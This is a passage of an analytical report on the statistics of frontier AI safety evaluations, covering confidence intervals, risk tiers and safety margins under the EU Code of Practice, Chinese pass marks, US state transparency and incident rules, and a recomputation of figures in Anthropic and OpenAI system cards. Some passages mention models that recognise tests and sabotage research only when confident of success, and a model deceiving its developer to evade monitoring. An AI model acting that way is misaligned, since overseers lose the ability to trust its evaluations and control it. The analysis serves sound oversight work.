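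For common harms, developers can also check their predictions after release. If testing put the rate of harmful answers below 1%, but reviewers find them in 30 of 1,000 randomly sampled real conversations, the test did not predict real use well. Developers cannot check predictions about rare catastrophes this way. They could review millions of conversations without seeing an attempt to build a weapon, and would learn very little about how the model would respond to one.

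### How far numbers can go

Grader error and contamination are the easiest of these errors to quantify because the developer can estimate the inputs and an auditor can repeat the calculation. A sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under different assumptions, can often be more useful than a single correction. For the 4% flag rate, the developer could publish the corrected rate for every plausible combination of the grader's error rates, and readers could choose the combination they find most credible.

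Under-elicitation is harder to quantify because nobody can measure what better testers would have achieved. Evaluators can instead calculate how large the error would have to be to overturn a claim. If a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 50%. A claim that its success rate is below 60% holds unless better elicitation would add more than about 10 points. Larger token budgets alone added about 12 points on two of the benchmarks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, so this claim would be fragile. A claim that the rate is below 90% would be much more robust.

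The developer could also ask experts for an estimate. If they expect better elicitation to add 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate for the same model becomes 50%. The standard error from sampling is 4.9 points, and combining the two independent sources gives

SE = √(4.9² + 5²) ≈ 7.0 points,

or an interval from 36% to 64%. This interval is probably more honest than the original one, but it rests on the experts' judgement. An auditor can check the addition and ask how the experts arrived at 10 points, but cannot confirm that 10 is right. The developer should therefore publish the sampling interval and the expert adjustment separately, so that an outsider can recompute the first and replace the second. Whatever uncertainty remains has to go into the safety margin.

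Test awareness is the hardest error to quantify. The calculation with 300 scenarios depends on the share that the model recognised as tests and on how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and a developer may have no good estimate of either. A number chosen without evidence would give a false impression of precision, so it is better to describe the problem in words. UK AISI did so after it tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research and found none. It warned that its method might not catch sophisticated models that attempt sabotage only when they are confident of success. It also said that it still had to widen the range of scenarios and improve its methods for dealing with test awareness.

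## Setting risk thresholds and safety margins

A developer must release a model or hold it back, whether it states its remaining uncertainty in numbers or in words. Under the Code, it first defines risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk tied to safeguards. It then measures what the model can do, compares the result with a tier, allows for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. An outsider can retrace that decision only if each step follows a stated rule. The Code sets much stricter requirements for the tiers than for the estimate of risk.

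### From a score to an acceptable risk

In the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define measurable, capability-based tiers for each of the four risks that it must always examine, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer may use other criteria only for additional risks it has identified itself, and only if tiers do not suit those risks.

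A developer can still release a model that reaches a tier, but the measurement determines which safeguards the model needs first, because the developer's framework lists them for each tier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows how this could work. A model reaches the template's cyberattack tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must verify the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

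This tier is measurable, but only with the right tasks. If a test has 100 tasks, 20 of which take experts about eight hours, and the model solves 8 of those 20, the upper bound on its success rate for eight-hour tasks is about 58%. Its score on the 80 shorter tasks does not show whether it has reached the tier. Other tiers are harder to measure. For chemical and biological weapons, the template presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on proxy tests as three models whose developers had already taken precautions. The template leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank. METR also warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm.

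Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm with state-of-the-art methods, but the estimate can be anything from a purely qualitative "moderate" to a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the usual practice as comparing test results with capability thresholds, which estimates capabilities rather than actual risks.

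The developer also sets the tiers. AI Frontiers sees an advantage in having companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than using their discretion around the time of release. This advantage is real but limited, because the rules do not stop a developer from raising a tier after a disappointing result if it can justify the change. The developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release, but it can update the framework later if it records how and why. An auditor should therefore compare the date of each tier with the date of the first test result.

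### Clearing the tier with the whole interval

Suppose the tier is a 50% success rate on a certain kind of hacking task, and a model solves 42 of 100 such tasks. Only an underestimate would be dangerous here, so a one-sided bound is appropriate:

0.42 + 1.645 × √(0.42 × 0.58/100) ≈ 0.501.

The upper bound is 50.1% (50.2% by Wilson's method), so the margin for sampling error alone exceeds the 8-point gap between the score and the tier. If the developer requires the entire interval to lie below the tier, this model fails. A model that solved 41 tasks would pass, with an upper bound of 49.1%.

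The table shows the chance that a developer treats a model as below the tier under this rule and under the simpler rule of checking whether the score is below 50%.

| True success rate | Score below 50%, 100 tasks | Upper bound below 50%, 100 tasks | Upper bound below 50%, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (below the tier) | 97% | 62% | 99% |
| 45% (below the tier) | 82% | 24% | 64% |
| 50% (at the tier) | 46% | 4% | 5% |
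| 55% (above the tier) | 13% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

If a developer wrongly clears a dangerous model, the public bears most of the harm. If it wrongly treats a safe model as dangerous, the developer pays for delay or extra safeguards, and its customers wait longer. The simple rule clears a model exactly at the tier nearly half the time. The whole-interval rule cuts that to about one time in twenty, but it also stops a model with a true rate of 40% in 38% of cases.

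It seems fair to put that burden on the developer, since only the developer can reduce it. With 400 tasks, the model with a true rate of 40% almost always passes. Under the simple rule, a developer instead gains from running a smaller test, because a model with a true rate of 55% scores below 50% about 13% of the time on 100 tasks and about 25% of the time on 20.

Another 300 tasks, at 20 hours of specialist work each, would take 6,000 hours, which is a reasonable objection. But a developer that cannot do this much work can instead assume that its model has reached the tier and apply the safeguards. According to METR's template, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did roughly this for biological risks in 2025, when they concluded that their models *may* have reached the threshold.

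#### Does the Code require this rule?

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that is "appropriate" and takes into account the limitations and uncertainties of the risk assessment, but it does not mention confidence bounds. Those uncertainties must include sampling error, even though the Code's examples are under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer could still argue that 8 points is an appropriate margin.

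Measure 4.2 makes that argument harder because it allows a developer to proceed only if the developer has determined that the risk is acceptable. Not having found the risk unacceptable is not enough. With 42 successes in 100, the data are compatible with a true rate on either side of the tier, so the developer cannot determine from them that the risk is acceptable. The natural reading is that the developer must run more tests, add safeguards or wait.

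#### The rest of the margin

The margin has to cover more than sampling error. The Code also lists improvements in capability after the assessment and the chance that someone circumvents the safeguards. Suppose the developer allows 10 percentage points for better elicitation and later improvements. The upper bound must then stay below 40%, and the highest score that clears the tier on 100 tasks falls from 41% to 32%. An outsider can recompute the part due to sampling and dispute the 10 points only if the developer reports the two amounts separately.

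If the developer relies on safeguards to make a more capable model acceptable, the safeguards need the same treatment. A filter that misses 3 of 300 independent attacks has a measured failure rate of 1%, but the one-sided upper bound is about 2.6%, so a developer that had promised a rate below 2% would have to keep testing.

The AI Office can check a developer's thresholds and margins in the Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer whose margin includes 10 points for elicitation could state that it will reassess the model if anyone publishes a scaffold that adds more than 10 points.

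### When a new model is no more capable than an old one

Appendix 2 of the Code exempts a developer from part of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer can treat the model this way if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk, and finds that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". If the model qualifies for a given risk, the developer no longer needs independent external evaluators for that risk before release, and need not give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the exemption covers the whole model, the developer need not publish a summary of its Model Report either.

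The phrase about the margin of error is ambiguous. It could mean that the test must be precise enough for its error to be negligible, or that the developer may ignore any increase smaller than the margin of error. The second reading would make the exemption easier to get with a smaller test, because a smaller test has a larger margin of error. It would also conflict with the same appendix's instruction that developers allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

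Medical researchers have a suitable method for this kind of claim, the non-inferiority test, which they use to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one. It works like the limit on uplift in a human study: the developer would set the largest tolerable gain in dangerous capability, Δ, in advance and require

(p_new − p_old) + 1.645 × √(p_new(1 − p_new)/n + p_old(1 − p_old)/n) < Δ.

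Suppose the new model scores 62% and the reference model 60%, each on its own 500 items. The difference is far from statistically significant, and a developer might call it negligible. But the left side is

0.02 + 1.645 × √(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500) ≈ 0.071,

so the data are compatible with a gain of about 7 points. The developer could claim the exemption only if it had shown beforehand that a gain of more than 7 points would not materially increase the risk. If both models answered the same 500 items and disagreed on 20% of them, the bound would be about 5.3 points.

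If two models both have a true score of 60%, ruling out a 3-point gain with 80% power takes about 3,300 items per model when each is tested on a separate set, or about 1,370 shared items when their results differ on 20% of them. That is feasible for the lightweight benchmarks the appendix refers to.

Because the condition covers every relevant benchmark, a literal reading is unworkable. With five independent benchmarks, a new model exactly as capable as the old one would score no higher than the old one on any of the five only about 3% of the time. Under the non-inferiority test, the same model would pass all five about a third of the time if each test had 80% power, so the developer should plan for more power on each.

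#### Small steps that add up

A model that qualifies for the exemption can apparently become the reference for the next one, provided that its developer has completed the rest of the risk assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report. If each of four successive models scores 3 points higher than the one before, and each gain counts as negligible, the fourth is 12 points above the original reference. The developer can prevent this by also comparing every new model with that original reference.

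The original reference model may be a weak basis for comparison. A model on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison then shows that the new model is about as capable as one whose safety nobody had to demonstrate through such an assessment.

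### China's pass marks

Chinese standards set the numerical thresholds that the EU's drafters left out. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, required providers to test models on samples of at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. Providers also had to draw at least 300 questions from a separate set that a model should refuse and at least 300 from a set that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

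A national standard with the same figures, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, includes only the 90% mark in its main requirements and moves the sample sizes and the 95% and 5% marks to an appendix labelled "for reference". This probably makes it easier for a provider to defend a different test method, but the standard is meant to support the official registration of AI services, and officials may still expect the reference method.

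An auditor can check a result against a fixed threshold, but the threshold alone does not set how sure the provider has to be. On a 300-question test with a 95% threshold, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 questions. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% should fail, and it would refuse 279 on average, but it would pass by chance about one time in ten. If a provider could draw three fresh samples and report the best, that chance would rise to about 28%. A model with a true rate of exactly 95%, which meets the standard, would fail about 43% of the time.

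These figures assume a very large pool of questions. The reference method specifies a pool of at least 500, and a sample of 300 covers most of a 500-question pool. A model that would fail to refuse exactly 35 of the 500 would pass only about 3% of the time. The mark is therefore a fairly reliable check of behaviour on the provider's own list, but a less reliable check of behaviour on all similar questions.

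To show with 95% confidence that the true rate on such questions exceeds 95%, the provider would need at least 292 refusals out of 300 instead of 285. Good models would often fail this test, since one with a true rate of 97% would pass less than half the time. The remedy is again a larger sample.

Europe could not simply copy these pass marks. They cover 31 kinds of objectionable content, such as incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breach of trade secrets. Each provider also builds its own question pools, so 95% may be much easier to reach with one provider's questions than with another's. TC260 told providers to watch for models that could deceive people, replicate themselves or help to create biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for those dangers. A 5% tolerance would be far too high for them, because an attacker with 20 independent attempts would get at least one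 answer about 64% of the time.

Still, unlike the Code, the Chinese approach lets anyone with the 300 results tell whether the model passed, and it prevents the developer from changing the pass mark after seeing them.

### Proposals for statistical certification

Two papers from 2026 try to combine a fixed threshold with a proper treatment of uncertainty. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying a model in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs it applies to. Then the developer samples the model's behaviour and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The model passes only if the bound is no higher than δ. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test against the same δ, so the certificate can be proved wrong.

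The measurement relies on two existing tools. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records how strongly the model favours its best wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to those values to estimate how often the model would fail. gRoMA averages the estimates over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any results between 0 and 1. To keep that margin below t with an error probability of α, the developer needs

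n = ln(1/α)/(2t²)

inputs. This is where the proposal gets into difficulty. Even if a test finds no failures, showing a rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 inputs by this formula, compared with 299 by the exact binomial one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and might lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

The difference is very large in the paper's main example, which applies aviation's failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour to a car's emergency braking system, with 99% confidence. If that rate is treated as a rate per input, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, while the exact formula requires 4.6 × 10⁹ trials without a failure. At a thousand tests a second, the first would take about 73 million years and the second 53 days. The example describes the procedure but doesn't test a real car, so it does not show that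 any system could earn the certificate.

The method is also poorly suited to language models. When researchers introduced random typing errors into a model's input, the results often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. In one check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That accuracy would be excellent for a 95% pass mark, but 0.17 points is more than a million times 10⁻⁹. RoMA also measures only failures from random variation, not those from deliberate attacks, which are central to the risk of misuse.

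The division of labour is the better part of the proposal, and it does not depend on RoMA. An authority could set a maximum failure rate for a safeguard, and the developer could test the safeguard against attacks written by independent red-teamers, using the ordinary binomial bound on the failure rate. This would stop the developer from choosing its own tier, which better statistics cannot do.

#### Pass, fail or undecided

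Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, add a 95% interval to an existing score that combines measures of a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness into one number between 0 and 1. A model passes if the whole interval is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. In a worked example with simulated agents, the score is 0.808 and the interval runs from 0.768 to 0.847. The system passes at a threshold of 0.75, but a threshold of 0.80 falls inside the interval, so the decision goes to a higher level.

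Sokolov and colleagues' main statistical contribution concerns scores that share test data. If two components are measured on the same cases, an unlucky sample can lower both scores, so their errors do not cancel as independent errors would. The paper multiplied the scores of two credit-scoring models tested on the same 300 loan records. The correct interval for the product ran from 0.787 to 0.867, but assuming independence narrowed it to between 0.796 and 0.857. A threshold of 0.79 falls below the narrower interval but inside the correct one, so assuming independence would give a pass that the data do not support. A developer could make the same mistake when combining its scores for several stages of a cyberattack.

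The proposed certificate records the test data, method, random seeds, covariance between components, and an expiry date, which is 90 days after issue in the example. An outsider who also had the underlying data could recompute the result. The expiry date suits models that change often.

A combined score is a poor basis for a safety threshold, however, because the choice of averaging rule can decide whether a model passes. In their own results for one credit model, the ordinary average of the components was 0.631 (interval 0.603 to 0.661), while the geometric mean was 0.535 (interval 0.492 to 0.567). At a threshold of 0.60, the model passes by the first method and fails by the second, with 95% confidence each time. Averaging also allows high accuracy to make up for low robustness, which nobody would want if the weakness let users extract instructions for a weapon. The three verdicts work just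 as well on separate scores, each with its own threshold.

### Harms with no base rate

Both proposals require events that can be counted. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure came from decades of expert deliberation in an industry that investigates its accidents. Levy and Perl concede that some uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive an acceptable rate, and no social consensus on one. The problem is worse for the catastrophes the Code covers, such as a pandemic started with a model's help.

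Observation alone could not supply the missing evidence in time. As an example of an overall risk tolerance, METR's template cites a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the annual risk stayed constant, it would take 29 years without such damage to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 10%. Four years without such damage would rule out only an annual risk above about 53%. The risk will not stay constant, because developers replace their models every few months.

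A developer can try to calculate the risk from its parts. Suppose ten groups a year seriously attempt a certain attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The annual chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to 18%. If only one group a year makes the attempt, that chance rises from 1% to 2%. An uplift study can provide evidence about the doubling, at least for the parts of the attack that volunteers can safely practise. No model evaluation can show whether there is one group or ten, and that number affects the result more than the doubling does.

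The objection therefore succeeds against any certificate that claims to bound the probability of a catastrophe, but it does not excuse a developer from quantifying the steps that come before one. Success rates on hacking tasks, the failure rate of a filter and the uplift in a controlled study all have denominators, and a developer can compare each with a threshold using the whole-interval rule. The Code's recitals support this view, since they stress the precautionary principle for risks that the data do not yet allow developers to assess fully.

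For the last step, a developer can be more honest by giving the qualitative estimate that Measure 3.4 permits than by giving a precise percentage, provided it shows what the estimate depends on. If the developer writes "moderate, assuming no more than two serious attempts a year" instead of just "moderate", the AI Office can question the assumption and has a reason to reject the conclusion if intelligence agencies know of ten attempts.

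## Writing the report, and what published reports leave out

The AI Office can question an assumption only if the developer has written it down. Under the Code, the assumption belongs in the Model Report, which the developer does not have to publish in full. The American states require a public transparency report. In practice, outsiders mostly work from system cards, the long documents that developers publish when they release a model, describing it and its test results.

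### What goes into a Model Report

Samwald and colleagues set out the contents in five measures.

| Measure | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Model description | Architecture, training, capabilities and expected uses; differences between versions; the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and its standing instructions |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins; what would undermine that conclusion; how the developer decided and whether outsiders influenced the decision |
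| 7.3 Risk analysis and safeguards | Risk estimates, all relevant evaluation results, safeguards and their limitations, and plans for developing the model over the next six months |
| 7.4 External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluator |
| 7.5 Wider changes in risk | Developments that matter beyond this model, such as a much more efficient training technique |

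Measure 7.3 matters most to someone who wants to retrace a score. It requires the developer to describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and to compare the scores with human baselines (where these apply), across model versions and across test settings. The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

The phrase "all results" could mean every score or every individual mark. The AI Office would need the individual marks to recompute an interval for clustered items. The Code's aim of assessing risk favours reading the phrase as every mark, but a developer that sent only the scores could reasonably argue that it had complied.

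The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help others interpret the results independently. Five samples reveal only very common faults. If a simulated network crashed in 20% of runs, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five samples shows a crash. With 95% confidence, five clean samples rule out only faults that affect more than about 45% of runs (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. It would need 59 clean samples to rule out, with the same confidence, a fault in more than 5% of runs, assuming its staff recognise every fault they see.

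### Deadlines, updates and the public summary

The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security laws require. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and the wider changes in risk, but need not include the evaluation results. People can therefore use a model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives most of the evidence for the developer's argument.

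A three-week delay is long at the current pace of releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, 69 days after the system card for version 5.1. Three weeks would have been 30% of the time that version 5.1 was the company's newest flagship.

A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computation at run time, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the tests did not reflect real use well. If the developer deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must update the report and complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

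Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. This does not apply if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model. Because new flagships appear every ten or twelve weeks, a developer can argue that a superseded model is no longer among its most capable. The six-month rule may therefore matter less than the rule on deliberate changes.

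The public gets much less. Developers publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken the safeguards. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level. A sentence such as "testing found moderate cyber risk" might meet this requirement, although readers could not recompute any results from it.

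### Transparency reports in the American states

The states require publication by default. The New York and Illinois laws let a developer use its system card as the transparency report if the card contains the required items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. For a large frontier developer, those items include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

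The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed, justify the removal and keep the original for five years. This rule is useful because outsiders can at least see where evidence is missing. But a developer that never mentions the number of test runs has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

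Large developers must also publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification, so the public can see whether a developer raised a danger threshold after a disappointing result. Under the European rules, developers must give the AI Office the same information within five business days, but they must publish only a summary, and only where necessary.

### Reporting incidents

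Incident reports show how well a safety evaluation predicted events. The Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, and the states set them by urgency.

| Regime | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model's weights | 5 days | Same |
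| The Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
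| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Appropriate law enforcement or public safety authority |

Under the Code, the reporting period begins when the developer knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. In New York and Illinois, it begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

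The state deadlines are shorter, but they apply to fewer events. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers and one patient dies. Under the Code, the developer has to report within five days because of the breach, or within two if the attack irreversibly disrupts the hospital's operation. In Illinois, the same event is probably not a critical safety incident, because the law there covers death or injury that results from stolen weights or from loss of control over the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Illinois law also covers one event that is missing from the Code's list, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

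The Code also requires more detail. After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. In New York and Illinois, the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from internal use. The public will see anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

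Comparing incidents with earlier predictions is best done promptly, because developers that follow the Code may delete incident records after five years, although they keep evaluation records for at least ten years after a model's release.

### Recomputing the figures in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats this model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

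The table shows what the card discloses alongside its main biological results and its general capability index.

| Evaluation | Sample and runs | Uncertainty reported | Basis of the marks | Can an outsider recompute the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen | 2 long tasks; number of runs not given | None in the text | Scored against a 0.80 benchmark | No |
| Virology questions with images | Number of questions and runs not given | 95% bootstrap interval | Multiple choice | No |
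| Evading DNA screening | 10 pathogens, 5 criteria; number of runs not given | 95% bootstrap interval | Automatic grader that Anthropic itself doubts | No |
| Designing RNA sequences | 1 challenge, 8 runs; 57 human participants | Range of the runs | Experimental measurements | Partly, from plotted runs |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | 1,000 sequences, 8 runs in each of 5 conditions | Distribution of the runs | Known laboratory outcomes | For variation between runs only |
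| Expert red-teaming | One plotted rating per expert and scenario | None | Experts with a published rubric | There is no interval, but readers can summarise the ratings again |
| General capability index | 46 units | 158.20 to 169.00 around 161.98 | Combined results of many tests | No |

Anthropic states the thresholds, publishes the rubric for the experts and admits that one of its graders may pass designs that would not produce a working virus. It also refers readers to earlier cards for fuller descriptions of the first three tests. Even so, nobody could reproduce the interval for any of the seven rows from the published figures.

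The virology questions show why a labelled interval is not enough. The card gives a mean over all trials with a "bootstrap 95% CI", but readers can't tell from that label whether Anthropic resampled runs or questions. Resampling runs gives an interval for accuracy on these particular questions, while resampling questions gives one for accuracy on all questions like them. The number of questions also matters. At the model's score of 0.58, the margin for similar questions would be about 5.6 points with 300 questions answered once each and 3.1 points with 1,000.

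Anthropic had also updated the software for this test. With the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. The update reversed the order of the two models and moved the gap between them by 7 points. Anthropic considers such differences unimportant for its CB-1 judgement, which seems right because every score is far above the experts' average of 0.221. But a developer trying to show that a new model was no more capable than an old one could not ignore a 7-point change from software alone.

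In the RNA test, the model gets measurements for a set of sequences, predicts the scores of others and designs new ones. Eight runs are plotted individually, which is the next best thing to publishing them. From eight visible scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, a reader could calculate a margin of

2.36 × 0.05/√8 ≈ 0.04.

The multiplier is 2.36 instead of 1.96 because eight runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. However, the figure leaves out any run that scored below the human median. If one run is missing, a reader can recover its score from the mean, provided the mean includes it. For example, if the seven visible runs average 0.80 and the mean of all eight is 0.75, the missing score is 8 × 0.75 − 7 × 0.80 = 0.40. If two runs are missing, the reader can recover only their average, so they cannot calculate the standard deviation. Leaving out the lowest scores also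 makes the model look more consistent than it is.

The number of attempts can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In the DNA screening test, Anthropic's level of "low concern" requires a model to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method. The new model met all five for one pathogen, and only once, so one success in several attempts appears to be enough. Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would clear all ten pathogens about 2% of the time with five attempts at each, 32% with ten and 89% with twenty. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts to judge how reassuring the result is.

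Readers also can't easily tell which version of the model produced each score. The summary of findings states that all the evaluations used the final version, but the methods section says that several scores come from an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Using that version kept refusals from lowering the scores, but Anthropic adds that some weaknesses it observed may be more pronounced in the earlier version, and that this modestly reduces its confidence. Listing the model version beside every score would remove the ambiguity.

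### Conclusions that rest on judgement

The missing intervals matter little for the CB-1 decision, because the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two pathogen-planning tasks, above the 0.80 benchmark, and Anthropic applied the safeguards. No score determines the more consequential claim, that the model falls short of CB-2.

The model passed the first of two benchmarks for notable capability on the RNA test and the only such benchmark on the virus-shell test. Anthropic still concludes that the model cannot replace scarce experts, because it rarely has new ideas, accepts weak plans too readily, sometimes misstates the conclusions of published work and gives badly calibrated technical advice. This evidence is plausible, and perhaps better than another multiple-choice score. But an outsider can't retrace the decision without a rule for how serious these weaknesses must be, or how much a model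 would have to improve before the conclusion changed.

In one exercise behind this judgement, five teams designed a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in language models. The biologist was a plant-disease specialist in two teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Anthropic agrees with its partner in the exercise that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

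Five teams are too few to support that. There are ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so if the two groups were equally good, the specialists would still take the top two places one time in ten. Rankings alone therefore could not have shown a significant advantage for specialists at the 5% level. Overestimating the help generalists receive would at least be a cautious error.

In the card, Anthropic is less cautious about manipulation. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without refusals scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test appears to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated. Both are fair criticisms of the test, but they do not show that the model is below the tier, so the Model Report would have to contain other evidence that the risk is acceptable.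 Anthropic handled CB-1 better, because it was unsure whether the model had reached that threshold and acted as if the model had.

For automated AI research, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and whether the model could replace its research staff. Anthropic answers the second question mainly from employees' experience of working with the model. It answers the first partly from internal measures that it removed from the public version of its August risk report. Readers learn that these measures do not show a doubling, but not whether the estimated acceleration is a factor of 1.2 or 1.9, or how uncertain the estimate is.

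Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment as numbered claims, so a critic can say exactly which one fails. The claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Four lines of argument support the claim that the probability of severe, pervasive misalignment having gone unnoticed is very low. If the four were independent and each cut the odds threefold, even odds would fall to 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1.2%. If all four depended on the same observation, the odds would fall only to 1 to 3, or 25%. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone which figure is closer, so a report of this kind should state how far its arguments rely on the same evidence.

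### Labels, settings and corrections at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations that inform a threshold decision from "additional informational assessments". Every developer could label evaluations this way. Without such labels, a reader of a long card can't tell which of several dozen scores the release decision depended on.

Some of the informational tests are very small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model's guesses were marked right or wrong and 15 of the 21 were right, the Wilson interval would run from 50% to 86%, so the model might be no better than chance. The true uncertainty could be larger, because results from the same academic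 may be alike. Another test, by Sequitur Research, simulates laboratory work on three harmless organisms. Even success with all three would be compatible with a true success rate of 37%.

OpenAI calls both tests exploratory, which is appropriate given their size. The numbers would be a problem only if a safety claim depended on them. Using unpublished experiments also has an advantage, because the answers are unlikely to be in the training data.

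Such a claim may need a precise comparison. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the card rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below that level. It rates both "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. To confirm that the models differ on self-improvement, the only rating that separates them, an outsider would need the rule that converts scores into ratings and an interval for Sol that stays below the threshold.

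The setting used for each score also matters. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings, and capability tests at maximum effort. Each choice is reasonable, because most people use the low settings and an attacker would use the highest. But if the model refuses 98% of harmful requests at low effort and solves 60% of hacking tasks at high effort, readers still can't tell how often it refuses at high effort, where it would be most useful to an attacker. The Code requires comparing scores across settings, which would fill that gap.

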